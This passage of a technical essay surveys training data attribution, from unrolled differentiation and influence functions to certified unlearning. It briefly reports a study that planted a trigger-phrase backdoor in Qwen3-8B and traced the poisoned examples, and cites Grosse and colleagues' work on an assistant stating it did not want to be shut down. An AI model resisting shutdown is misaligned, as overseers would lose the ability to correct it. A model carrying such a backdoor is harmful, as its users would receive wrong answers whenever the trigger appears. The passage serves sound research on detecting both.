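1. Train the model and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the final state of training, which includes the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights.
2. Go back one step, and restore the state and the batch from that point.
3. Record how the weight of each example in the batch affects the output through this step.
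4. Convert the gradient with respect to the later state into a gradient with respect to the earlier one, and repeat from step 2 until the first training step.
5. Add up each example's effects over all steps.

The REPLAY algorithm reconstructs earlier states when needed instead of storing them all. For $T$ training steps, it keeps about $\log T$ states in memory and performs about $T+T\log T$ steps.

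Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups of training examples, retrained without them using the same random choices, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. They also tested two existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (the fast curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models). With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while the existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions and answers, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were about the right size as well as in the right order.

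The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the other methods don't aim to predict the result of retraining the same run. A method that perfectly predicted the average effect over many runs could still do badly here if much of the effect in each run is specific to that run. The low scores therefore reflect both approximation error and this difference in target. MAGIC's result is still remarkable, because it means that over a complete run from random weights, the effect of removing 500 images is close to the sum of 500 separate slopes, one per image.

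That additivity weakens for larger deletions, and MAGIC's LDS declines as the removed share rises towards 20%. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and found an LDS of 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed and 0.78 when 5% was removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work well, which probably makes its outcome easier to predict.

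MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not greatly change the slope. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom had to add a constant inside Adam's square root to stop the derivatives from exploding. They also suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out everything the model learned in those first steps, when Kwok and colleagues found runs easiest to divert.

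Computation is a further limit, because scoring one output takes three to five times as much as training the model. Scoring 500 outputs separately would therefore take the computation of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen and colleagues reduce this with sketching, which estimates many quantities from a few combined measurements. Because differentiation is linear, a single backward pass can process a weighted sum of many outputs. Their method, SPELL, chooses these sums one after another and reconstructs each output's scores from the measurements.

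With 50 backward passes for 500 outputs, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the stories, again with 1% of the data removed. With 100 passes, it reached 0.45 and 0.55. It did better than the alternatives with the same budget, but with 50 passes, a tenth as many as MAGIC needs, it was less than half as accurate as MAGIC. A second method, MAGE, reproduced the full table of scores with a smaller total error than SPELL but predicted retraining less well. Outputs with large scores dominate the total error, whereas the LDS counts every output equally.

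### How far back a derivative remains useful

Deng and colleagues examined where unrolled estimates go wrong. Their target leaves an example out of the update at one particular step, instead of out of every pass through the data, and then repeats the rest of the run unchanged. They found that the optimiser matters a great deal. Earlier unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train modern models with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. These are the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for the highest and lowest learning rates they tried:

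| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
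| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca (instructions) | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca (instructions) | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the amount of training after the example appeared. On MNIST, the corrected method ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, at all three learning rates tested. It was much less accurate for early batches. A ranking of the whole dataset therefore mixes good estimates for late examples with poor ones for early examples.

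Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the first-order approximation. Some of it may instead come from the method they build on, which also approximates each batch's Hessian from gradients. They didn't test MAGIC, which avoids the Hessian approximation.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on much longer runs. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from random weights. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as $88\times2=176$, procedures in words, and code. The test was 200 problems that required adding first and then multiplying, a kind the models never saw in training. The larger model eventually solved all of them.

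The full run of the smaller model took 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backward, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$. The largest single-precision number is about $3\times10^{38}$, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient on the way back made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another.

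With only 12 retrained subsets per seed, values this low are compatible with either no relation or a moderate one. Limiting the gradient also means that it is no longer the exact derivative. But removing the limit would hardly help, because a slope that large can describe only extremely small changes in the data. The CIFAR-10 run that MAGIC predicted well had only about 600 steps.

The results were far better over short windows. Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, using text it had not yet seen. They scored only those steps, then removed 1% of the new text and retrained from the same checkpoint. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the other, which began as the model was solving its first test problems. Gradient similarity at the starting checkpoint reached at most 0.21.

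For the smaller model, 100-step windows gave an LDS of 0.57 to 0.94 with 256 blocks of text per batch. The LDS was 0.28 at 200 steps and −0.08 at 400, so accuracy can disappear within a few hundred steps. These tests also restart from a checkpoint, so they are closer to further training than to retraining from scratch. They measure what a block of text contributed during 100 steps, not its contribution to the finished model.

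### Rankings that hold for only one run

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the scores carried over to other runs. They scored identical blocks of text in windows with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rank correlation between the scores was never above 0.09, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Estimation error can't explain the disagreement, because the scores predicted retraining within a run, so the blocks that mattered most really did differ from run to run.

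Patterns by type of data did carry over. In the window where the model began to solve the test problems, worked examples and isolated facts made up more than twice their expected share of the most helpful 5% of blocks. They were similarly overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, while web text was rare in both groups. So a type can contain many influential blocks even when its average score is close to zero, and a high share among the helpful blocks doesn't show that the type helps overall.

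To find out whether it does, Lee and colleagues deleted one type at a time and trained for eight passes through the remaining text, with three seeds each:

| Deleted text | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |

The order of the four types matches their order among the most helpful blocks. Four items would match by chance one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. Worked examples also share the test's format, so deleting them may have removed the format as much as the arithmetic.

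These results limit the uses of a same-run score. A developer choosing text for the next model can't use a ranking that a new seed would reshuffle, but could use the patterns by type. If a rights holder's payment followed the score of a single block, it would depend partly on the random seed.

### The distribution over runs

The other kind of retraining target covers all the models that a training procedure might produce. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each run as one draw from a probability distribution. Removing an example changes that distribution, and they define its influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. The definition leaves open how to measure the difference:

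- Mean influence is the change in the average output, which is the $\bar\tau(z)$ defined earlier.
- Variance influence is the change in how much the output varies between runs.
- Wasserstein influence is the smallest average distance (in the root-mean-square sense) by which one would have to move the outputs to turn one distribution into the other. It responds to changes in the mean, the spread and the shape.

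A training example can change the spread of predictions across runs without changing their mean. This happens in the two-weight model if the target of example 2 is 1 instead of 3 and the initial value of $b$ varies randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Every run trained on both examples ends at $a=1$, $b=0$, so the test prediction is always 0. Without example 2, $b$ stays at its initial value, so the predictions still average 0 but have a standard deviation of 1. Example 2 therefore has zero mean influence, even though it is the only reason the runs give the same prediction.

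Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the models' predictions for the test input differ sharply. On MNIST, they found examples whose removal made the output vary less between runs but hardly changed its average. Someone who wants training to give repeatable results would look for such examples, but a ranking by average effect would not reveal them. Neither would the LDS, because it compares only average outputs.

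To avoid retraining without the removed data, they train several models on the full data, compute the unrolled derivative for each, and use it to shift that model's output. The shifted outputs approximate the distribution that retraining would produce. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, they were closer to the retrained distribution than the original outputs were, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. But the method has the same weakness as other first-order estimates. In the two-weight example, each converged run has a slope of zero, so the method would predict no change in spread.

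Mlodozeniec and colleagues also reinterpret influence functions' poor record in leave-one-out tests, which they describe as noisy but not broken. They report that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. That alone is weak evidence, because removing one example changes the distribution so little that predicting no change would also come close. The concrete experiment is more convincing because it compares the prediction with the original distribution.

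### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions from unrolled differentiation without assuming convexity. They consider stochastic gradient descent that continues indefinitely and settles at a local minimum. Their main conditions are:

- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
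- The example's gradient at the minimum has no component in flat directions, since otherwise the response would grow without limit.
- The curvatures that aren't zero stay above some positive value.
- Training converges to the minimum fast enough.

Under these conditions, the response of the weights to down-weighting the example approaches

$$H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)+r_{\text{flat}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the minimum that the run reached. The pseudoinverse $H^{+}$ inverts the nonzero curvatures and ignores the flat directions, so the first term is the influence function. The second is a movement in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. If training instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some direction, they expect the response to diverge.

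They checked this on the concrete data, where the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolling and by influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates. The flat directions had almost no effect on the measured outputs, so ignoring them made little difference there.

The same formula follows from a second theorem, which assumes that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises. When this distribution is concentrated near the lowest losses, shifting each model trained on the original data by its own influence function reproduces the distribution for slightly reweighted data as closely as any such smooth shift can. The theorem also requires the example to have the same loss at every global minimum.

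These results weaken the claim that influence functions answer only a local question, but "local" can refer either to where the counterfactual starts or to how large a change in the data it considers. The unrolled response describes a run in which the example has slightly less weight from the first step. If the influence function equals that response, it also describes the effect of retraining from scratch with that small change in weight, even though it is computed at the final weights without reference to the earlier steps.

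The second kind of locality remains. In the original two-weight model, the unrolled derivative and the influence function both approach zero, as the theorem predicts, but removing example 2 changes the test prediction by 2. The theorem relates these two slopes to each other, and neither necessarily predicts the effect of removing an example completely. The experiments with MAGIC suggest that, in some short runs, slopes predict the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data well enough. They don't show that this holds for a rare example that is the model's only source for something it learned.

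Much of current practice also fails to meet the conditions. Developers stop training long before the weights settle, and in the full run that Lee and colleagues examined, the gradient kept growing instead of approaching a limit. For such a model, the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement. It is more relevant to small models trained to convergence, or fine-tuning runs that end close to a minimum.

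### A distribution around one model

A distribution over weights need not represent different training runs. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define one around a single trained model:

$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big)$$

Weights are more probable if they fit the training data well and lie close to the trained weights $\hat\theta$. The local Bayesian influence of example $z$ on an output $f$ is the negative covariance

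$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big)$$

which equals the rate at which the average of $f$ changes when the example gets more weight. To estimate it, Kreer and colleagues let the weights wander around $\hat\theta$ by gradient descent with added noise, and record how the losses on training and test examples rise and fall together. The method never computes or inverts a Hessian. To first order it gives the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ in the role of damping.

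The higher-order terms can give nonzero influence to examples that an ordinary influence function scores as zero. In the original two-weight model, both training examples have zero ordinary influence because the model fits them exactly. But if the output is half the squared error on the test input $(0,1)$ with target 2, and $\gamma$ is close to zero, each example has a local Bayesian influence of about $-0.5$. More weight on either example narrows the range of values of $b$ that fit the data, which lowers the average test loss even though the average of $b$ stays at 2.

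Kreer and colleagues describe their method as a case of distributional attribution that measures a shift in the mean. It still measures a local response, because the distribution is centred on one trained model and $\gamma$ keeps it there. In the two-weight model, every training run ends at $b=2$, so the outputs don't vary between runs. The covariance instead captures variation in how well nearby weights would fit the data.

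Despite this, the scores predict retraining about as well as EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on smaller datasets. They do worse than EK-FAC for a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. For the largest models they timed, with 400 training sequences and 18 test sequences, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. Like damping, $\gamma$ and the amount of noise help define the target, and there is no established way to choose either.

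## The argument for the local response, premise by premise

The case for making the local response the target of attribution comes in pieces from several papers. Bae and colleagues argue that retraining brings in effects nobody asked about and that most applications can do without it. Wei and colleagues add that many people have only a finished model and want to know about that model. Put together, the argument has four premises:

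1. People who use attribution ask about the model they have.
2. Retraining mixes an example's effect with the effects of chance and extra training.
3. The local response is one well-defined quantity that avoids both.
4. Most uses of attribution don't need to know what a retrained model would do.

If all four were true, attribution scores should estimate the local response, and it would hardly matter that they fail to predict retraining.

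### The model people have

Wei and colleagues point out that the final model is the one people will use. Ilyas and Engstrom also start from the observation that people often ask about an individual model, but they conclude that attribution should measure same-run retraining. The premise is compatible with both that target and the local response, because one can ask either what an example contributed to a particular model or how sensitive that model is to the example.

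Any effect is a difference between the actual model and an alternative, and the alternative doesn't have to resemble the actual one. So a defender of the local response can't reject same-run retraining just because it produces a different model. Many users can't rerun the training, but that doesn't support the local response either, since it limits only what they can measure.

Researchers can also study a finished model without any counterfactual training. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built PRISM, a language model that forms each prediction from a small set of learned vectors called prototypes. Extra loss terms during training pull each prototype towards the model's internal representations of similar passages, tying it to a neighbourhood of training text. To attribute an output to a training passage, Ley and colleagues identify the prototypes the two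 share and test what happens when they turn those prototypes up or down. They consider retraining targets important but "not the only ground truth" for explaining a particular trained model.

In one test, Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 of 16,384 prototypes whose favoured words matched a filter for sexual content. Across 50,000 pairs of generated texts, the average score for such content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, with almost no change in text quality. This is good evidence about how the finished model produces such text, but not about which training passages caused the behaviour, because the researchers chose the prototypes by their vocabulary. They also note that retraining could change the earlier layers, which decide which prototypes become active, and they want attribution to remain open to calibration against retraining when the question is about retraining.

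### Chance and extra training

Bae and colleagues object to the effect of extra training, but this arises only when retraining starts from the trained weights. One can subtract the effect by also continuing training on all the data, which removed much of the disagreement in their own check. Retraining from scratch on the original schedule involves no extra training.

Chance is harder to remove. Averaging over many runs removes it, but the result no longer describes one particular model. Fixing the random choices keeps the particular model, but the measured effect can then include small differences that later training steps happened to magnify. A defender of the local response can fairly say that no retraining target describes one particular model and is also free of chance. SOURCE's target is a compromise between the two.

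The local response also depends on chance, because it is measured at the finished weights, which depend on the random seed. K and Søgaard found influence scores just as unstable across initial weights as leave-one-out effects. This instability matters to someone who wants to judge the data, but not to someone who asks about one trained model.

Treating the variation between training runs purely as noise can also hide an effect of the data, because the amount of variation can depend on the dataset. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training examples whose removal changed the spread of the outputs more than their mean. Ilyas and Engstrom describe the variation between runs as fundamentally unattributable to data. This is right about why one seed gives a higher output than another on the same dataset, but not always about how much the outputs vary.

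### One local response or many

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* is the most direct test of whether the local response is a single quantity. Li and colleagues define influence by three choices:

- The behaviour $B$ is the measured output, such as the loss on a test example.
- The intervention $\mathcal{P}$ is what happens to the training example, such as removal or extra weight.
- The training process $\mathcal{T}$ turns that intervention into a new model, for example by one gradient step or by retraining.

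For a test query $q$ and training example $k$, the influence is

$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}})-B(q;\theta_{\mathcal D})\big]$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal D}$ is the actual model and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ is the model that the intervention and process produce. Familiar methods differ in these choices:

| Method | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Add weight to the example | One gradient step |
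| TracIn | Add weight to the example | Sum of effects along the training path |
| Influence function | Add an infinitesimal weight | Re-optimisation near the trained weights |
| Leave-one-out | Remove the example | Retraining |

Gradient similarity and influence functions estimate local responses to different training processes. The PBRF and further training would each need a separate row in a table.

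To find out how much these choices matter, Li and colleagues trained their regularised logistic regression on 20,000 FashionMNIST images until the gradient was practically zero, so neither unfinished training nor multiple minima can explain any disagreement. They then varied one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples for each query. They repeated the comparisons with a non-convex model, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using 500 training examples per ranking.

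The measure of agreement is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

| What differs | Comparison | FashionMNIST, convex | CIFAR-10, non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss or margin over the best wrong class | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | Loss or score of the correct class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | Removal or extra weight of 0.001 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
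| Intervention | Removal or extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Process | One step or five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Process | One step or re-optimisation | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the premise. A $\tau$ of 0.04 means that one gradient step and re-optimisation put about 52% of pairs in the same order, against 50% by chance. The two methods also matched on whether an example raised or lowered the output only 52% of the time. The rankings are more similar at the top, where the two lists of the most influential 5% shared 38% of their members on FashionMNIST and 28% on CIFAR-10. Someone who needs only a few of the most influential examples would therefore get some of the same ones from either method, but the order of the rest depends almost entirely on the method.

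The CIFAR-10 results for the intervention call for more caution. After Li and colleagues aligned the signs, removal and extra weight agreed on the direction of the effect only 5% to 11% of the time, far below chance. One likely explanation is that the network had not converged, so re-optimisation moved the test loss the same way under both interventions. Aligning the signs would then turn this shared movement into disagreement. If so, these two values mostly reflect extra training, the effect that Bae and colleagues wanted to exclude.

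The re-optimisation result also depends on damping. Li and colleagues used a damping constant of 0.01 when comparing re-optimisation with a single step, although the weight penalty was 0.0001. In directions that the data barely constrain, this damping shrinks the response about a hundredfold. Elsewhere in the paper they used no damping or a constant of 0.05.

A small example shows that damping alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the test gradient is 1 in both. Training example A has a gradient of 1 in the first direction only, and training example B has a gradient of 0.2 in the second direction only. With damping of 0.01, their scores are

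$$\frac{1}{1+0.01}\approx0.99\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.2}{0.01+0.01}=10$$

so B ranks far above A. With damping of 1, the scores are 0.5 and about 0.2, and A ranks first. The order switches at a damping of about 0.24. Neither the data nor the trained model determines which side of that value is right.

So there is no single local response, but each version is well defined once someone specifies the behaviour, intervention, process and damping. The PBRF takes most of these choices from the influence formula, which is why critics can call it tailored, and it still leaves the damping open. Retraining also has to be specified, because its result depends on the seed, the schedule and the number of examples removed, so being well defined doesn't favour either target.

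### Which uses need the retrained model

Bae and colleagues base the fourth premise on the uses that motivated influence functions, such as explaining predictions, relabelling harmful examples, poisoning attacks and making predictions fairer. These uses have different requirements.

Finding wrong labels needs only a ranking good enough to tell a person where to look. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them with wrong labels, and scored each image by its effect on 5,000 trusted images. The results below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which would be 1 for perfect detection and are about 0.20 for random ranking:

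| Method | Loss | Score of the correct class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| TracIn | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The influence function does better than TracIn when the measured output is the loss or the margin, but worse when it is the correct-class score. The choice of output can therefore matter as much as the choice of method. Removing the top tenth of TracIn's ranking and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the output was the correct-class score and by 1.1 points when it was the loss. None of these methods retrains the model to compute its scores, so the premise holds for this use.

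It fails for poisoning, because the attacker plants examples in data that somebody else will train on, and the attack succeeds only if the victim's new model misbehaves. The local response of the attacker's own model is at best a proxy for that result.

Choosing pretraining data is a mixed case. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper, separates removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mixture of sources, and warns that an estimate of one action's effect doesn't justify taking another. Its main example is work by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions to trace toxic outputs of a language model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents cut it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 21%.

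Document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and penalised particular tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The influence scores helped identify what to change, but the raw document ranking poorly predicted the effect of deletion.

The same position paper explains why past influence is a poor guide to what to train a model on next. Text that helped build an ability may be redundant once the model has learned from it, while other text becomes useful only after the model has learned the prerequisites. The paper therefore defines the value of a data change relative to the current checkpoint, the data mixture and the remaining training budget. Further training with the planned change comes closest to measuring this value, but even then a score for removing old text doesn't measure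 the effect of adding new text. The paper reports no new experiments but proposes comparing attribution-based selection rules with simpler ones at the same total compute.

### Examples the model has already fitted

An example can determine a weight and still have no local influence, as example 2 does in the two-weight model. That model uses squared error, whose gradient is exactly zero when the fit is perfect. Classifiers and language models use cross-entropy, whose gradient never reaches zero, so the problem may not carry over to them.

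Suppose a two-class classifier has a weight $b$ that starts at 0 and affects only one of its $n$ training examples. Let $b$ be the log-odds of that example's correct class and $p$ the resulting probability. The gradient of the example's loss is $-(1-p)$, and the curvature of the average loss in this direction is $p(1-p)/n$. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the example changes $b$ by

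$$-\frac{(1-p)/n}{p(1-p)/n+\lambda}$$

Without damping, this simplifies to $-1/p$. Retraining from scratch leaves $b$ at 0, so the true change is $-b$. For 1,000 training examples, the results are:

| Probability of the correct class | Retraining from scratch | Influence, no damping | Influence, damping 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.2 | −1.11 | −0.01 |
| 0.99 | −4.6 | −1.01 | −0.001 |
| 0.9999 | −9.2 | −1.00 | −0.00001 |

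As the model fits the example better, the effect of retraining without it grows and the damped influence shrinks. Without damping, the influence stays near 1 because the gradient and the curvature shrink together. But the undamped PBRF has no solution here for full removal, since nothing limits how far the weights can move to raise the example's loss. In a real network, other examples usually constrain the same weights, so the contrast between retraining and damped influence should be weaker.

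A defender of the local response can reply that a score near zero is correct, because a short period of further training without the example would hardly change the model. That is true and useful for planning such training, but it doesn't help explain where a behaviour came from.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. The trigger then worked 81% of the time. With the answer's score as the measured output, ranking examples by gradient similarity at the final model identified the 500 poisoned examples with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.22, against about 0.10 for a random ranking. TracIn, which also uses earlier checkpoints, reached 0.87. Removing the top tenth of its ranking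 cut the trigger's success rate to 5.3%, almost the same rate as when the poisoned examples themselves were removed.

We would expect this gap between the two methods if the poisoned examples changed the weights a lot early in fine-tuning and only a little once the model had fitted them, but the gap doesn't prove that they did. LESS, which combines gradients from several checkpoints, reached only 0.18, so using earlier checkpoints isn't enough to guarantee a good result.

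### Data that sets off an early change

One reader raised a related objection in the comments on *influence functions why what and how*, a forum post explaining Anthropic's influence paper by Grosse and colleagues. The reader asked why anyone interpreting a model should care about the proximal Bregman objective when the real interest is in retraining, and whether one could still say that the model had relied on a training sample to produce an output.

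The person who replied accepted that the approximation loses information. In particular, if some data was instrumental in a phase transition (an abrupt change in what the model has learned) during training, the local score will not capture that effect. But they argued that we can still learn about generalisation by considering "retraining" from a point closer to the final model.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* shows how influence can change during such a transition. The paper uses Bayesian influence, the covariance-based score that Kreer and colleagues also use. During a transition, suppose the weights have probability $\pi$ of being in the old phase and $1-\pi$ of being in the new one. The difference between phases then contributes

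$$\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i\,d_j$$

to the covariance, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the differences in average loss between the two phases on the training example and the test example. If these differences are 1.5 and 0.8, the contribution is 0.30 halfway through the transition and 0.012 when the new phase has a probability of 99%. Once the transition is complete it is zero, so a score computed from the finished model leaves it out entirely.

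A test of this used a small linear network that learns the features of living things. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. More weight on the dog example helps the network learn about sparrows in the first stage, because both are animals. The extra weight hurts its learning about sparrows in the next stage, when it has to tell mammals from birds.

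Leave-one-out retraining showed a similar pattern when its effects were measured throughout training. Removing examples only during a short window had the largest effect when the window coincided with the peak in influence. This supports interpreting the peaks causally, at least in a model simple enough to analyse by hand. The paper also reports that, in language models, influence between structurally important tokens, such as delimiters, changes suddenly at times that match known stages of learning.

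These results don't necessarily favour retraining. An example that helps early and hurts later can have a net effect near zero on the final model, so ordinary leave-one-out retraining would detect neither effect. A transition may also depend on thousands of similar examples, so that removing any one would change nothing. Removing a whole type of data is more informative, as when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked arithmetic examples.

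An early effect also has to last to matter for the finished model. Speck and Shepard inserted passages that had no detectable effect on the output by the end of training. Kwok and colleagues, however, made tiny early changes that could send a network into a different basin. So the objection is strongest for data that determines which solution the model reaches, and weak for data whose early effect later training erases.

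The forum reply also cited work by Grosse and colleagues, who had used local scores to look for the training sequences that most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, all of the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the statement but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences shared few words with the statement but had similar themes, including a computer that pleads with its crew to stay and a man trying to survive in a desert.

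The person who replied took this as a sign that the scores can show what kind of information a model extracts from a certain type of text, even if they don't show what would have happened without a particular passage. This claim is more modest and more plausible. The paper also found that influence fell almost to zero when the order of key phrases was reversed, which supports the claim and fits the difficulty language models have in learning "B is A" from "A is B".

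But a thematic match between a passage and an output doesn't show that the passage helped produce the behaviour. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the pretraining data and included only some of the model's layers. To connect a behaviour to an early change, a developer needs checkpoints from around that change, because the training path contains information that the final checkpoint has lost, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* points out.

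## Unlearning: which model should deletion produce?

Unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Researchers call these examples the forget set and the remaining data the retain set. Much of the early research responded to European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. Developers also want to remove poisoned or mislabelled data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge.

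The standard definition of successful unlearning compares the result with a model that never trained on the forget set. A local response still looks well suited to the task, because retraining for every request takes too much compute and most practical methods adjust the weights of the already trained model.

### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

Let $S$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $A$ the training algorithm, including its random choices. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the trained model, the forget set and the data, and returns an edited model. It achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

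$$\Pr[U(A(S),F,S)\in R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S\setminus F)\in R]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The definition adapts differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the edited and retrained models have the same distribution and the unlearning is exact.

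Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, interpret the definition as a limit on anyone who tries to tell an edited model from a retrained one. The tester's false positive and false negative rates must satisfy

$$\mathrm{FPR}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR}\ge 1-\delta$$

and the same inequality with the two rates exchanged. If $\delta=0$ and the two error rates are equal, the tester must be wrong at least 47% of the time when $\varepsilon=0.1$, but only 0.7% of the time when $\varepsilon=5$.

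The target is therefore a distribution over runs, as in the distributional attribution of Mlodozeniec and colleagues. An edited model is acceptable if it is a typical result of retraining without the forget set, even if it differs from what this particular run would have produced.

A local response can fail this test completely. In the two-weight model, removing example 2 gives $b=2$ under the local response and $b=0$ under retraining, so anyone who can read $b$ can tell the two models apart. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with one weight per training example, where shrinking the weight isn't enough because any value other than zero reveals that the example was in the data.

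The only known way to unlearn data exactly in a non-convex model is to retrain all or part of the model. A developer can divide the data among several sub-models and retrain only those that saw the forget set, but this saves no computation if the forget set is spread across all of them. Approximate methods start from the trained weights. In a 2023 competition that Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues describe, nearly 1,200 teams wrote algorithms to delete users' photographs from a model that predicts age from faces. Each algorithm had about a fifth of the time that retraining would take, but the organisers scored the results against models retrained from scratch.

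### When a local step reaches the retrained model

Guo and colleagues prove that one local step can be enough for linear models with a convex loss and a weight penalty. If $w^*$ denotes the trained weights, their deletion update is

$$w^-=w^*+H_{-z}^{-1}\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the gradient of the deleted example's loss, plus its share of the weight penalty. This is a Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation. It resembles the influence function but uses $H_{-z}$, the curvature of the loss without the deleted example.

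That change makes a large difference in the two-weight model with a weight penalty, where the ordinary influence function predicted almost no effect. Without example 2, the only curvature in the direction of $b$ is the penalty's 0.01, so the Newton step moves $b$ from 1.97 to 0.

For squared error, the quadratic approximation is exact, so the step produces the retrained model and $\varepsilon=0$. For logistic regression, the curvature changes as the weights move, which leaves a small gradient at the new weights. Guo and colleagues bound the size of this gradient by

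$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)}$$

where $C$ limits the size of one example's gradient, $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature changes, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight penalty. The error therefore shrinks with more data and a stronger penalty.

The direction of even a small leftover gradient can reveal information about the deleted example. To hide this information, the developer adds a random linear term to the training loss before any deletion request. For $\delta=0.0001$, the standard deviation of this noise must be about $4.4/\varepsilon$ times the bound on the leftover gradient. The bounds add up over successive deletions, and once their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain from scratch.

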